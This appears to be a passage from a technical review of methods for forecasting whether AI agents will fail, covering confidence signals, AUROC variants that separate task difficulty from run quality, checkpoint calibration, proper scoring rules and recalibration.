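Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signals to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one BrowseComp example, the agent had to identify a headmaster of the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s. It first searched for headmasters who had become ambassadors, with a confidence of 70% and then 65%. It switched to headmasters whose students had won a Nobel Prize (60%), and then searched for both conditions together (55%). That search led to the right answer, Francis L. Bartels, and confidence rose to 85%, 90% and 95% as the agent checked it. The first three confidence scores were for searches the agent abandoned, and the lowest was for the search that worked.

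The researchers counted switches by searching the agents' text for 24 patterns, such as "let me try a different approach". They checked the results against their own reading of 200 BrowseComp runs by GLM-4.7. Nearly every switch the search found was real, but it missed about a quarter of the real switches. Even so, it found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% of runs on the Chinese version of BrowseComp and 37% of HLE runs. BrowseComp runs had 8.5 switches on average.

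If switching is the cause, confidence should become more informative once the agent has settled on a direction. In the five steps before the last detected switch, the correlation between confidence and a correct answer was below 0.15 for every model and benchmark. Five steps after the switch, it was between 0.3 and 0.5. Differences in question difficulty do not seem to explain the increase. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones.

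This evidence fits the explanation but does not establish it, because steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run. Confidence could become more informative because the agent has gathered more information by then. Comparing steps at the same distance from the end, with and without a recent switch, would help separate the two explanations. The finding is also of little use to an operator during a run, since nobody can tell at that point whether a switch is the last.

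Confidence diverged late between successful and failed runs. Final confidence was 15 percentage points higher than the average over the first 70% of the run when the answer was correct, and 6 points lower when it was wrong.

### Retrying afterwards or intervening midway

Li and colleagues then compared acting on confidence during a run with acting on it afterward. During the run, they used the method described earlier, in which an agent reconsiders its next action when its confidence is below a threshold, and set the threshold at 80%. After the run, they used the version of BrowseConf that restarts the agent if its final confidence is below 90% and tells it which answer it had rejected. They allowed up to ten attempts and counted every step of both methods, including the extra reasoning.

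Restarting took a similar number of steps and gave both models higher accuracy on all three benchmarks. Accuracy rose with each further attempt. In web research, an operator with compute to spare should therefore let runs finish and repeat the doubtful ones.

The experiment changed both the timing and the type of intervention, though. One method asks the agent to think again within the same run, and the other gives it a fresh start and a known wrong answer to avoid. Some of the difference may come from the fresh start. Neither method stops a run early and restarts it, so the experiment also doesn't show whether doing that would save money.

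A second model that monitors the agent's behaviour may give earlier warning than the agent's own stated confidence. In a small experiment, Li and colleagues had GLM-5.1 read the first part of GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs and look for signs such as repeated failed searches. GLM-5.1's predictions had an AUROC of 0.62 at 10% of the run and 0.68 at halfway, compared with 0.56 for stated confidence at both points. By the end of the run, stated confidence was far better, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81 for GLM-5.1.

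### TRACER's early warnings in customer service

A much more optimistic result comes from Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, who report that their score typically signals failure within the first 3.3% to 12.5% of a run. They tested it on τ²-bench with agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini. The score combines token probability with signs of trouble in the conversation. The risk at step *t* is the largest of four components:

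*rₜ* = max(*Uₜ*, *α* × repetition, *β* × tool gap, *γ* × customer gap)

*Uₜ* is the average negative log-probability of the step's tokens, leaving out numbers, common words such as "the", and tokens the model was nearly certain of. Repetition is high when the agent's text closely resembles something it wrote a few steps earlier. The tool gap measures how much a tool call differs in meaning from its result, and the customer gap does the same for the agent's message and the customer's reply. The constants *α*, *β* and *γ* set the weight of each sign. The score for the whole run combines the highest step risk with the average of the riskiest steps.

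Over whole runs, TRACER had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.81, better than the entropy, stated-confidence and semantic-entropy scores it was compared with. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, 97% of failed retail and telecom runs and 68% of failed airline runs had crossed a set TRACER threshold by 20% of their length. For the two Gemini models, the reported median time at which failed runs first crossed the threshold was typically 3.3% to 12.5% of run length.

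These crossing times come only from failed runs. A threshold low enough for every run to cross it at the first step would detect every failure immediately, but it would not help predict which runs will fail. Tayebati and colleagues do not report how many successful runs crossed the threshold. They say only that the threshold is based on AUROC, which does not determine a specific value.

Their other figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose an alarm flags 97.3% of failed runs, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro on retail tasks, and a share *f* of successful ones. In every pair with a flagged failure and an unflagged success, the failure has the higher risk score, so the AUROC must be at least as large as the share of such pairs:

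AUROC ≥ 0.973 × (1 − *f*)

The whole-run AUROC for these tasks was 0.673, so *f*, the share of successful runs the alarm would have flagged, is at least 0.31. The share is probably higher, because it would be this low only if the score ranked all other pairs wrongly. The estimate is approximate, since the score that triggers the alarm may differ from the whole-run score.

The earliest crossings are hard to interpret as signs of a run going wrong. In a 30-step run, the 3.3% mark is the first step, when the agent has seen little more than the customer's request. A high score there may reflect a difficult request, or it may be common to all runs, since a lookup call and the record it returns can look very different even when nothing is wrong.

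False alarms also build up over a run, because the operator checks the score repeatedly. If a successful run has a 2% chance of crossing the threshold at each step, and the steps are independent, it has a 55% chance of crossing at least once in 40 steps. *E-valuator* (2025) therefore defines the false-alarm rate as the chance that a successful run crosses the threshold at any step. It takes the highest score from each successful run in a separate sample and sets the threshold at a value that few of these scores exceed. The time at which failed runs cross the threshold is informative only when reported with this kind of false-alarm rate.

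*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes an early-stopping system called FailFast–RestartSmart, which learns to predict failure from partial runs and restarts the unpromising ones. It used 14.6% to 20.4% fewer tokens at a false-positive rate of 5%.

### Whether the kind of task explains the difference

Early signals could be more useful in customer service than in web research, because an early mistake is more likely to decide the outcome. An agent can abandon a web search and lose only the time spent, but a wrong refund or a deleted file is harder to undo.

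Li and colleagues tested this idea on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents run commands that change files and programs. The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence for the three models they tested on both terminal and web-research tasks. The web-research values are averages over three benchmarks.

| Model and tasks | 20% of run | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, web research | 0.533 | 0.583 | 0.532 | 0.855 |
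| Qwen3.5-27B, Terminal-Bench | 0.674 | 0.655 | 0.710 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, web research | 0.561 | 0.585 | 0.593 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, Terminal-Bench | 0.760 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.866 |
| GLM-4.7, web research | 0.576 | 0.594 | 0.625 | 0.852 |
| GLM-4.7, Terminal-Bench | 0.660 | 0.717 | 0.716 | 0.789 |

Early confidence was more informative on Terminal-Bench for all three models. Agents also switched direction less often there, with a switch detected in 50% of runs. The kind of task therefore matters, but confidence was barely more informative 70% of the way through a run than at 20%, so it may mostly reflect which tasks are hard.

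This result can't confirm TRACER's claim, because the two studies measured different signals and only Li and colleagues compared failed runs with successful ones at each point. In Tayebati and colleagues' study, stated-confidence and entropy scores often predicted outcomes about as well as guessing, even for complete runs.

How well a model's activations predict failure early in a run also varies between tasks. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) trained probes on small open-weight models to predict failure among the runs still in progress at each round. On TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, the AUROC after one round was 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. On WebShop, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 after one round to 0.90 after three, while Llama-3.2-3B's was near chance early on. The paper's system therefore learns at which rounds to stop runs, instead of using one fixed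 decision point for every model and task.

### Calibration at each checkpoint

An operator watching a run needs the forecast to be right when they read it. Lin and colleagues propose trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), which applies the ECE formula to checkpoints instead of runs. It compares each forecast made during a run with the run's final outcome, so a run with ten checkpoints counts ten times unless runs are weighted equally.

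TC-ECE pools all checkpoints, so early and late errors can cancel. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the ECE and the signed gap at each step number. The signed gap is the average forecast minus the success rate of the runs that reached that step. It shows the direction of the error and needs less data than the ECE. The largest ECE at any step is harder to interpret, because small groups of runs produce large errors by chance. In Lin and colleagues' simulation of a perfectly calibrated forecast, this maximum was typically more than twice the pooled value.

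The study tested the measure on four models. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same 300 HotpotQA questions, with at most six steps per question. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B did household tasks in ALFWorld, with at most 50 steps per task. At every step, the agent stated its chance of eventual success. For comparison, the study also fitted a forecast that used only the number of steps so far.

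| Agent | Early gap (percentage points) | Late gap (percentage points) | Which ranked runs better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −9.6 | +28.6 | No clear difference |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +24.5 | +60.8 | Stated forecast |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −11.7 | +42.0 | Step number |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +30.1 | +83.2 | Step number |

All four agents were much too confident late in their runs. Qwen2.5-32B went steadily from 17 points underconfident at step 1 to 32 points overconfident at step 6, but its pooled TC-ECE was only 0.125. Gemini's late overconfidence was measured at just 13 checkpoints, so its size is uncertain.

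Part of this drift arises because successful runs tend to finish earlier. Suppose half of 100 runs will succeed, and 40 of the 50 successes finish by step 20. Of the 60 runs still going, only 10 will succeed, or 17%. An agent that forecasts 50% throughout is calibrated at the start but 33 points overconfident after step 20. To stay calibrated, it has to treat still being unfinished as evidence that it will fail.

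The step number captures this information, so it predicted success well on ALFWorld, with an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B's runs and 0.768 for Llama's. The stated forecasts had AUROCs of 0.533 and 0.293. The step number was much less useful on HotpotQA, where most runs were about equally short.

Llama's AUROC of 0.293 could result from pooling checkpoints, even if its forecasts did not rank runs backwards at any given step. The gaps imply that its average forecast rose from about 60% in the first ten steps to more than 80% in the last ten, when nearly all the remaining runs were failures. Pooling therefore compares many high forecasts from failing runs with lower ones from successful runs. Hathidara likewise warns that pooled scores mix foresight with how far a run has progressed.

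ALFWorld agents change their environment, as Terminal-Bench agents do, but their stated forecasts were poor. Lasting changes to the environment are therefore not enough to make early confidence informative, although the ALFWorld models were also much smaller.

The ALFWorld runs also leave little time for a warning. An error here is a step that takes the agent further from its goal. In runs with an error, the first one came on average 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama. Both models' confidence in their action at that step was about 85%. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before the error. But at most 10% of runs with an error succeeded, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps the agents used up in recovering.

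### A proper score for updated forecasts

*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, May 2026) proposed the Trajectory Proper Score (TPS), a single number for comparing two agents' forecasts over a run. Measuring calibration at each step doesn't give such a number. A score is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected result only by stating the true probability. One example is the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. If the true chance of success is 60%, a forecast of 60% has an expected log score of −0.67, and a forecast of 90% has a worse one, −0.98.

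Simpler ways of scoring a whole run can lose this property. Suppose the true chance of success is 50% at the first step and 80% at the second, and the evaluator averages the two forecasts before computing the Brier score. Honest forecasts average 65%. The agent would get a better expected score by stating 100% at the second step, because that raises the average to 75%, which is closer to 80%. If the evaluator scores only the last forecast, the agent can state anything at earlier steps without affecting its score.

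TPS scores every forecast separately and then adds up the results:

TPS = Σₜ *wₜ* × *S*(*Fₜ*, *Y*)

*Fₜ* is the forecast at step *t*, *S* is any strictly proper score and *wₜ* is a positive weight. Raghu and colleagues prove that honest forecasts at every step maximise the expected total when the weights are fixed in advance. By default, they give early steps more weight because early errors can affect everything that follows:

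*wₜ* = 2(*T* − *t* + 1) / (*T*(*T* + 1))

In a run of four steps, the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. They depend on the run's length *T*, which creates a problem when length is related to success. Suppose successful runs take 10 steps and failed runs take 30. The first forecast then has a weight of 0.18 in successful runs and 0.065 in failed ones. If half the runs succeed, an agent maximises its expected log score for the first step by forecasting 74% instead of 50%. The proof covers only runs of one fixed length, so it does not rule this out. Weights that depend only on the step number would avoid the problem.

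A test with Gemma 4 31B on 201 τ²-bench runs shows what TPS adds to AUROC. The agent's stated confidence was nearly always around 90%, 95% or 100%. Recalibrating it changed the AUROC by only 0.01 but improved the log version of TPS by 5.67 nats. The exact size of the improvement means little, because a forecast of 100% for a failed run has a log score of minus infinity unless the evaluator sets a limit. A comparison with a constant forecast is more informative. Even after recalibration, stated confidence scored only 0.008 nats better than forecasting the average success rate for every run.

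Raghu and colleagues also extend TPS to runs that hit a step limit before their outcome is known. On WebShop, 145 of the 308 runs they analysed ended this way. These unfinished runs were three times as long as the finished ones, but the agent's average confidence was almost the same in both groups, so leaving out the unfinished runs would hide a weakness of the forecast. The exact method weights the success and failure scores by the chance that the run would have succeeded had it continued. Since that chance is usually unknown, they also offer a simpler version that treats unfinished runs as failures.

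Both versions assume that the limit is unrelated to how the run is going. This fails if the operator uses the forecast to stop runs that look hopeless, because the forecast then determines which outcomes anyone observes. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend switching off such interventions while testing a signal, or correcting for them.

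## Whether a signal forecasts the run or only the difficulty of the task

A score can rank runs well just by being lower for harder tasks, without reflecting anything about the run it came from. Such a score can help an operator decide which tasks to give an agent, but not whether to stop an attempt and retry the task.

### Two Django tasks

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (EsfandyariDoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, October 2026) uses two tasks from SWE-bench Verified to illustrate the problem. Both are repairs to Django, a Python web framework. The same agent attempted each task ten times and solved one nine times and the other once.

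Suppose a forecast uses nothing from the runs and gives every attempt at the easy task a 90% chance of success and every attempt at the hard task a 10% chance. The 20 runs contain ten successes and ten failures, which makes 100 pairs of one success and one failure.

| Successful run | Failed run | Pairs | Ranking | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Hard task | 9 × 9 = 81 | Right | 81 |
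| Easy task | Easy task | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Easy task | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong | 0 |

The total is 90 out of 100, so the AUROC is 0.90. Within each task, the AUROC is 0.50, because all ten attempts have the same score. The forecast is also perfectly calibrated, so measuring calibration error would not reveal the problem either.

The AUROC over all runs is a weighted average of two parts:

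pooled AUROC = *w* × AUROC within tasks + (1 − *w*) × AUROC across tasks

Here *w* is the share of success–failure pairs in which both runs attempt the same task. In the example, *w* is 0.18 and the AUROC across tasks is 81/82, or 0.988, which gives 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) derives the same formula for models that reason through mathematics problems without tools. If a model attempts each problem only once, *w* is zero. A high AUROC from such data can't show on its own that a signal distinguishes good from bad attempts at the same problem.

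### Four versions of AUROC

Hathidara defines four versions of AUROC for scores that an agent gives at every step. Each step counts as a success if its run succeeded, and the versions differ in which steps they compare.

| AUROC | What it compares | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a successful run with any step of a failed run | Which results from a mixture of tasks to check first |
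| Between-task | The same steps, with each score replaced by the average for its task | Whether to attempt a task |
| Within-task | Steps from successful and failed runs of the same task | Whether to stop this attempt, or which of several attempts to submit |
| Depth-matched within-task | Steps with the same number, from successful and failed runs of the same task | Whether to stop this attempt at this step |

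Pooled AUROC is a reasonable measure for some purposes, such as when a reviewer has time to check only a tenth of an agent's finished work. In that case, it makes no difference whether a result is doubtful because the task was hard or because the attempt went badly. But a high pooled AUROC is not evidence that the signal detects when a run is going wrong.

Researchers can compute within-task AUROC only from tasks with at least one success and one failure. Hathidara gives each of these tasks equal weight, while EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues weight them by their number of pairs, so the two studies' figures are not strictly comparable.

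### Run length and other shortcuts

Comparing attempts at the same task removes the effect of difficulty but not of run length. Suppose a task has a successful run of 10 steps and a failed run of 30, and a score falls by one at every step. Two thirds of the failed run's steps come after step 10, so they score below every step of the successful run. The remaining third have the same step numbers as the successful run, so the ranking there is no better than guessing. The AUROC is 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 0.83, even though the score depends only on the step number. The score would not help an operator at step 5, when it is the same for both runs.

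Hathidara therefore computed AUROCs for the step number alone, much as Lin and colleagues did in the study described earlier. The table compares the step number with the stated confidence of two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its 14-billion-parameter version, on 128 ALFWorld tasks. Neither model was trained to state its confidence.

| AUROC | Confidence, 7B | Step number, 7B | Confidence, 14B | Step number, 14B |
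|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, all steps | 0.740 | 0.817 | 0.698 | 0.755 |
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.499 | 0.722 | 0.500 |
| Between-task, first three steps | 0.825 | Not reported | 0.830 | Not reported |
| Within-task, first three steps | 0.606 | Not reported | 0.456 | Not reported |
| Within-task, all steps | 0.651 | 0.750 | 0.653 | 0.683 |
| Depth-matched within-task, all steps | 0.633 | 0.5 by definition | 0.616 | 0.5 by definition |

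Over all steps, the step number predicted the outcome better than stated confidence did for both models, even within tasks. In the first three steps, the step number was no better than guessing, so it can't explain the AUROC of confidence there. But that early confidence mostly reflected the task. It ranked tasks well for both models, while its within-task AUROC was slightly above 0.5 for the smaller model and slightly below for the larger one. These within-task figures come from only 20 and 22 tasks with mixed outcomes.

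The depth-matched AUROCs are the best evidence in the table that stated confidence contains some information about the attempt. Both models' 95% intervals are above 0.5 (0.565 to 0.715 and 0.572 to 0.667), but the AUROCs are low. Training the smaller model to forecast its own success mainly improved its ranking of tasks, as the next section describes.

Entropy also overlaps with length. On recorded runs of the untrained 7B model, low entropy predicted success with an AUROC of 0.741 in ALFWorld, 0.667 in TextWorld (a set of text adventures) and 0.806 in WebShop. A forecast from the step number and the length of the model's output did better in all three, with AUROCs of 0.769, 0.849 and 0.858. After Hathidara removed the part of entropy that could be predicted from step number and output length, its AUROCs were 0.707, 0.586 and 0.810. Length therefore accounts for little of entropy's AUROC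 outside TextWorld. Difficulty may account for much of the rest, but this can't be tested with only one run per game.

A forecast can also score well because the evaluation pools different agents or benchmarks. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) examines forecasts that compare an agent's ability with a task's estimated difficulty. Assigning every task the same difficulty still gave an AUROC of 0.715, because the forecasts still ranked strong agents above weak ones. Assigning each task its benchmark's average difficulty gave 0.806, although such a forecast cannot distinguish between two tasks from the same benchmark.

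### Five sets of repeated attempts

EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues measured these effects on public collections of runs in which the same model attempted the same task several times. Most of the tasks are software repairs, but LiveClawBench covers ten domains. The last column gives the share of model–task combinations with mixed outcomes.

| Collection | Models | Runs | Tasks | Mixed outcomes |
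|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Three Llama 3 models | 80,036 | 3,591 | 22% |
| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 6,306 | 28% |
| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 6,834 | 134 | 22% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Laguna-XS.2 | 5,000 | 500 | 41% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5,000 | 500 | 35% |

More than 99.93% of the success–failure pairs in these data compare runs of different tasks or different models. With 500 tasks, a random pair has about a 1 in 500 chance of sharing a task, and the actual share is lower because many tasks have only successes or only failures. If 0.07% of pairs share a task, raising the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.00035 to the pooled AUROC, provided the ranking of the other pairs stays the same.

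The researchers then tested how well a forecast can do without information from the run itself. Their difficulty oracle scores each run by how often the same model failed in its other attempts at the task. Its pooled AUROC was 0.945 on the SWE-agent runs and 0.974 on SWE-rebench. The paper's abstract gives 0.945 as the maximum. The oracle's within-task AUROC is 0.5 when it assigns every attempt at a task the same failure rate.

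Bulut notes that leaving the current run out of its task's success rate ranks every failed attempt above every successful attempt at the same task. In the Django example, each successful attempt at the easy task would get a success rate of 8/9 from the other nine runs, while the failed attempt would get 9/9. The resulting within-task AUROC of 0 therefore gives no information about the attempts.

An operator who gives an agent a new task has no earlier outcomes to use. Forecasts from the text of the bug report and the project's name had pooled AUROCs of only 0.598 on SWE-agent and 0.616 on SWE-rebench. Good labels can help much more. On LiveClawBench, the benchmark's own difficulty and domain labels for each task gave a pooled AUROC of 0.826. Predictors that used the run itself had pooled AUROCs of 0.732 to 0.752 and within-task AUROCs of 0.498 to 0.542.

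The same pattern appears in 10,832 runs on τ²-bench. The failure rate in a model's other attempts at the same task had a median AUROC of 0.855 across 18 combinations of domain, model and agent configuration. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* tested different agents on τ²-bench and found that the average AUROC for signals was between 0.53 and 0.68 with a fixed scoring rule. If the operator can check the outcomes of a few earlier attempts, they may therefore be more useful than any of those signals for ranking runs of many tasks.

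### Weak early signals, especially for strong agents

To find out what can be learned from the runs themselves, EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues trained predictors on features of the first few turns, such as the number of error messages, repeated text and the variety of tools. The table gives the results for the SWE-agent runs.

| Turns observed | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
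| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Within-task AUROC rose even among runs that lasted at least ten turns, from 0.509 after the first turn to 0.598 after the tenth, so the increase up to turn 10 is not explained by short runs dropping out of the later rows. On SWE-rebench, within-task AUROC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from turn 2 to turn 20, while pooled AUROC was 0.660 to 0.672.

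Other researchers' monitors did no better early in a run. The study rebuilt Automata, which reduces a run to a sequence of activity states, and matched its published pooled AUROC of about 0.80 on complete SWE-agent runs. After one turn, the rebuilt monitor's within-task AUROC was 0.507. Another monitor, EarlyEval, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had done anything, and a within-task AUROC of 0.49 to 0.52 after one step.

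Automata also measures how much a test's AUROC can rise when runs are cut at a percentage of their final length. Its AUROC was 0.630 a quarter of the way through, but 0.566 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run. Final length alone had an AUROC of 0.614, so much of the apparent gain came from knowing the final length, which nobody knows during a run.

Probes on the models' activations had average within-task AUROCs of 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2. Laguna had 142 mixed-outcome tasks, enough to rule out values of about 0.554 or higher but not a weak signal of, say, 0.53. A simple forecast from the length of the text so far beat the Laguna probes on pooled AUROC at every checkpoint, but its within-task AUROC was only 0.502 to 0.503. The early success of the probes in *Doomed from the Start*, described in the previous section, may therefore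 also be partly due to task difficulty.

Failures were easier to detect in weaker agents. Within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest of the 17 LiveClawBench models, and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Its correlation with capability was −0.66. In the SWE-agent runs, the AUROC after ten turns was 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter one. Weak agents may fail in more obvious ways, such as repeating a command that does not work, although the models also differ in other respects. A signal that works on small open-weight models may therefore be less useful for the strongest agents.

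### How good a signal must be before stopping pays

The researchers also tested whether early stopping saves money. They replayed recorded runs with a fixed budget of tokens and counted how many different tasks an agent solved. At each turn, a policy chose an unsolved task, drew one of that task's recorded runs at random and subtracted the run's tokens from the budget.

One policy chose the task with the best estimated chance of success per token and updated its estimates after each result. The first estimates came from another model's record on the same tasks. With this policy and 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 162 of the 500 tasks, compared with 53 when it took the tasks in turn. It solved 173 with a policy given the true success rates. Both of the policies that beat taking turns also used each task's average token use, which an operator would not know in advance.

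Starting estimates from poorly matched runs can reduce the number of tasks solved. On SWE-rebench, estimates from the SWE-agent runs led to 46.1 solved tasks, compared with 52.5 when there was no starting information.

Stopping unpromising runs worked much less well than choosing tasks. On 250 of Laguna's tasks, the researchers used Automata to stop unpromising runs after five turns. This solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than choosing tasks well, depending on the budget, and did not beat taking the tasks in turn. Using both methods solved slightly fewer tasks than only choosing tasks, but the differences were compatible with zero.

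The researchers also simulated monitors with known within-task AUROCs. Stopping runs after five turns increased the number of solved tasks only if the AUROC was at least about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they had tested had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55. A monitor that made most of its mistakes on hard tasks needed an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor did not help with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, probably because a policy with a small budget can attempt only tasks that the agent nearly always solves.

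These thresholds account only for tokens used and tasks solved. An operator who wants to prevent wrong refunds might accept a much weaker signal, because one bad refund can cost more than many wasted runs. The thresholds also apply to stopping after five turns, when signals are weak. The early-stopping system FailFast–RestartSmart, which did save tokens, raises no alarms in the first 20 steps. It was also trained on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task.

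### The same test for confidence, probability and entropy

EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues tested mostly behavioural monitors and activation probes, so their results do not measure how well stated confidence, token probability or entropy distinguishes attempts at the same task. The results show what these signals have to be tested against, but few studies have the data for that test.

| Study | Signals | Scored runs per task | Evidence within tasks |
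|---|---|---|---|
| Hathidara, live ALFWorld runs | Stated confidence | Several | Depth-matched AUROC of 0.62 to 0.63 |
| Hathidara, recorded runs | Entropy, log-probability | One | None possible |
| Li and colleagues | Stated confidence, perplexity, entropy | Eight | Only a split by difficulty |
| Ou and colleagues | Stated confidence | Ten | Comparison of weighted and plain votes |
| *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* | Token probability, entropy, self-assessment, agreement | One | None possible from the scored runs |
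| *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* | Token probability | One | None possible |

Li and colleagues could compute within-task AUROCs for all their signals from their existing web-research runs, but their paper reports only AUROCs across tasks. The within-task AUROC for agreement between runs would be exactly 0.5, because all eight runs of a question share one score.

Their split of GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions by difficulty gives indirect evidence about stated confidence. In the medium group, where three to five of the eight attempts succeeded, confidence had an AUROC of 0.82 five steps after the agent's last change of direction. A score that depended only on the question could reach at most 0.625 in this group, if half the questions had three successes and half had five. That limit is approximate here because the analysis left out runs without a detected change of direction. The gap is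 still large enough to suggest that late confidence reflects the attempt as well as the question, although run length may contribute to the gap. The confidence-weighted votes of Ou and colleagues, described earlier, suggest the same for gpt-oss-120b.

The closest evidence on entropy and token probability comes from reasoning problems without tools, such as the weak link between low entropy and right answers in *ExTra*. Bulut tested whether the early part of a run contains information about the attempt itself, using two small open-weight models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. The baseline used only the model's identity and facts about the problem, such as its difficulty level, topic and length. Adding 15 measures from the first 512 tokens, including entropy and the improbability of the chosen tokens, raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.054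 to +0.167, so the result shows no clear gain but is compatible with a moderate one.

Bulut also rebuilt a published activation probe using 128 mathematics problems with 256 attempts each. After four tokens, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, but only 0.496 on the 22 problems where outcomes varied enough to compare attempts. In a later check, the probe gave some information about individual attempts, mostly in three problems that the model rarely failed. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had sometimes answered without reasoning first.

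## What recalibration and training do to the signals

An operator who knows the outcomes of earlier runs can use them to correct an agent's scores or to train the agent to state better forecasts. Correction takes almost no computation and can repair forecasts that are uniformly too high or too low. Training takes far more computation, but it can also change which runs get the highest scores.

### Fitting a curve to labelled runs

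Recalibration uses runs with known outcomes to fit a curve that maps the raw score to the success rate. Platt scaling uses the logistic curve described earlier for the InterCode runs, which has two fitted numbers, *a* and *b*. If the raw score *c* is already a probability, *z* is usually its log-odds, ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)), and the recalibrated log-odds are *az* + *b*.

The fitted *a* and *b* are the values that make the known outcomes most probable. Temperature scaling fits only one number, the temperature *T*. It is the special case of Platt scaling with *b* = 0 and *a* = 1/*T* (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). A stated confidence of 100% has infinite log-odds, so the operator must first replace it with a value such as 99%.

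The table applies both methods to the five runs used earlier to illustrate AUROC, of which the first two succeeded. The settings are illustrative.

| Method | Forecasts for the five runs | Average | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.917 |
| Temperature scaling, *T* = 2 | 0.81, 0.75, 0.75, 0.70, 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.917 |
| Platt scaling, *a* = 1, *b* = −2.5 | 0.61, 0.42, 0.42, 0.32, 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.917 |

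Only Platt scaling brings the average down to the success rate of 0.40, since no temperature can move these forecasts below 50%.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found a similar difference on single questions. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the stated confidence of Llama-3.2-3B had an ECE of 0.568. Temperature scaling lowered it to 0.302 and Platt scaling to 0.008. An ECE of 0.302 would be expected if the model answered about 20% of the questions correctly and temperature scaling had lowered its forecasts to about 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the raw ECE was 0.176, and both methods brought it below 0.03. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) also found temperature scaling generally ineffective. Platt scaling is the safer choice for agents, because they often fail most of their runs and still state high confidence.

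Other methods fit more flexible curves. Isotonic regression fits any step function that never decreases, and histogram binning replaces each score with the success rate of its bin. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematics questions, isotonic regression often reduced calibration error the most. But flexible methods can also fit chance patterns in the labelled data. In the test of Llama-3.2-3B, histogram binning raised the ECE on MMLU from 0.176 to 0.232.

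### Why the ranking stays the same

AUROC depends only on which run in each pair has the higher score. If the curve *f* rises throughout, *f*(*cᵢ*) > *f*(*cⱼ*) exactly when *cᵢ* > *cⱼ*, so the AUROC doesn't change. Xuan and colleagues applied temperature scaling with *T* = 1.5 to the stated confidence of three search agents on three sets of questions. The ECE fell in all nine cases, for example from 0.528 to 0.500, while the AUROC stayed the same to three decimal places.

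Recalibration does change the ranking of runs in some cases. The flat parts of an isotonic curve create ties, which can change the AUROC slightly. If the fit gives a negative *a*, the curve falls and reverses the ranking, so an AUROC of 0.30 becomes 0.70. This can correct a signal that ranks runs backwards, provided there are enough labelled runs to be sure of the direction. A calibrator that combines several scores, such as Holistic Trajectory Calibration, can also reorder runs.

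With a single rising curve, however, a reviewer who checks the least confident tenth of runs will get the same tenth as before.

### A fitted curve and a new agent

A recalibration curve fitted to one agent's runs may be wrong for another's. On mathematics questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* found that a curve that transfers from one dataset or model to another may not transfer in the opposite direction.

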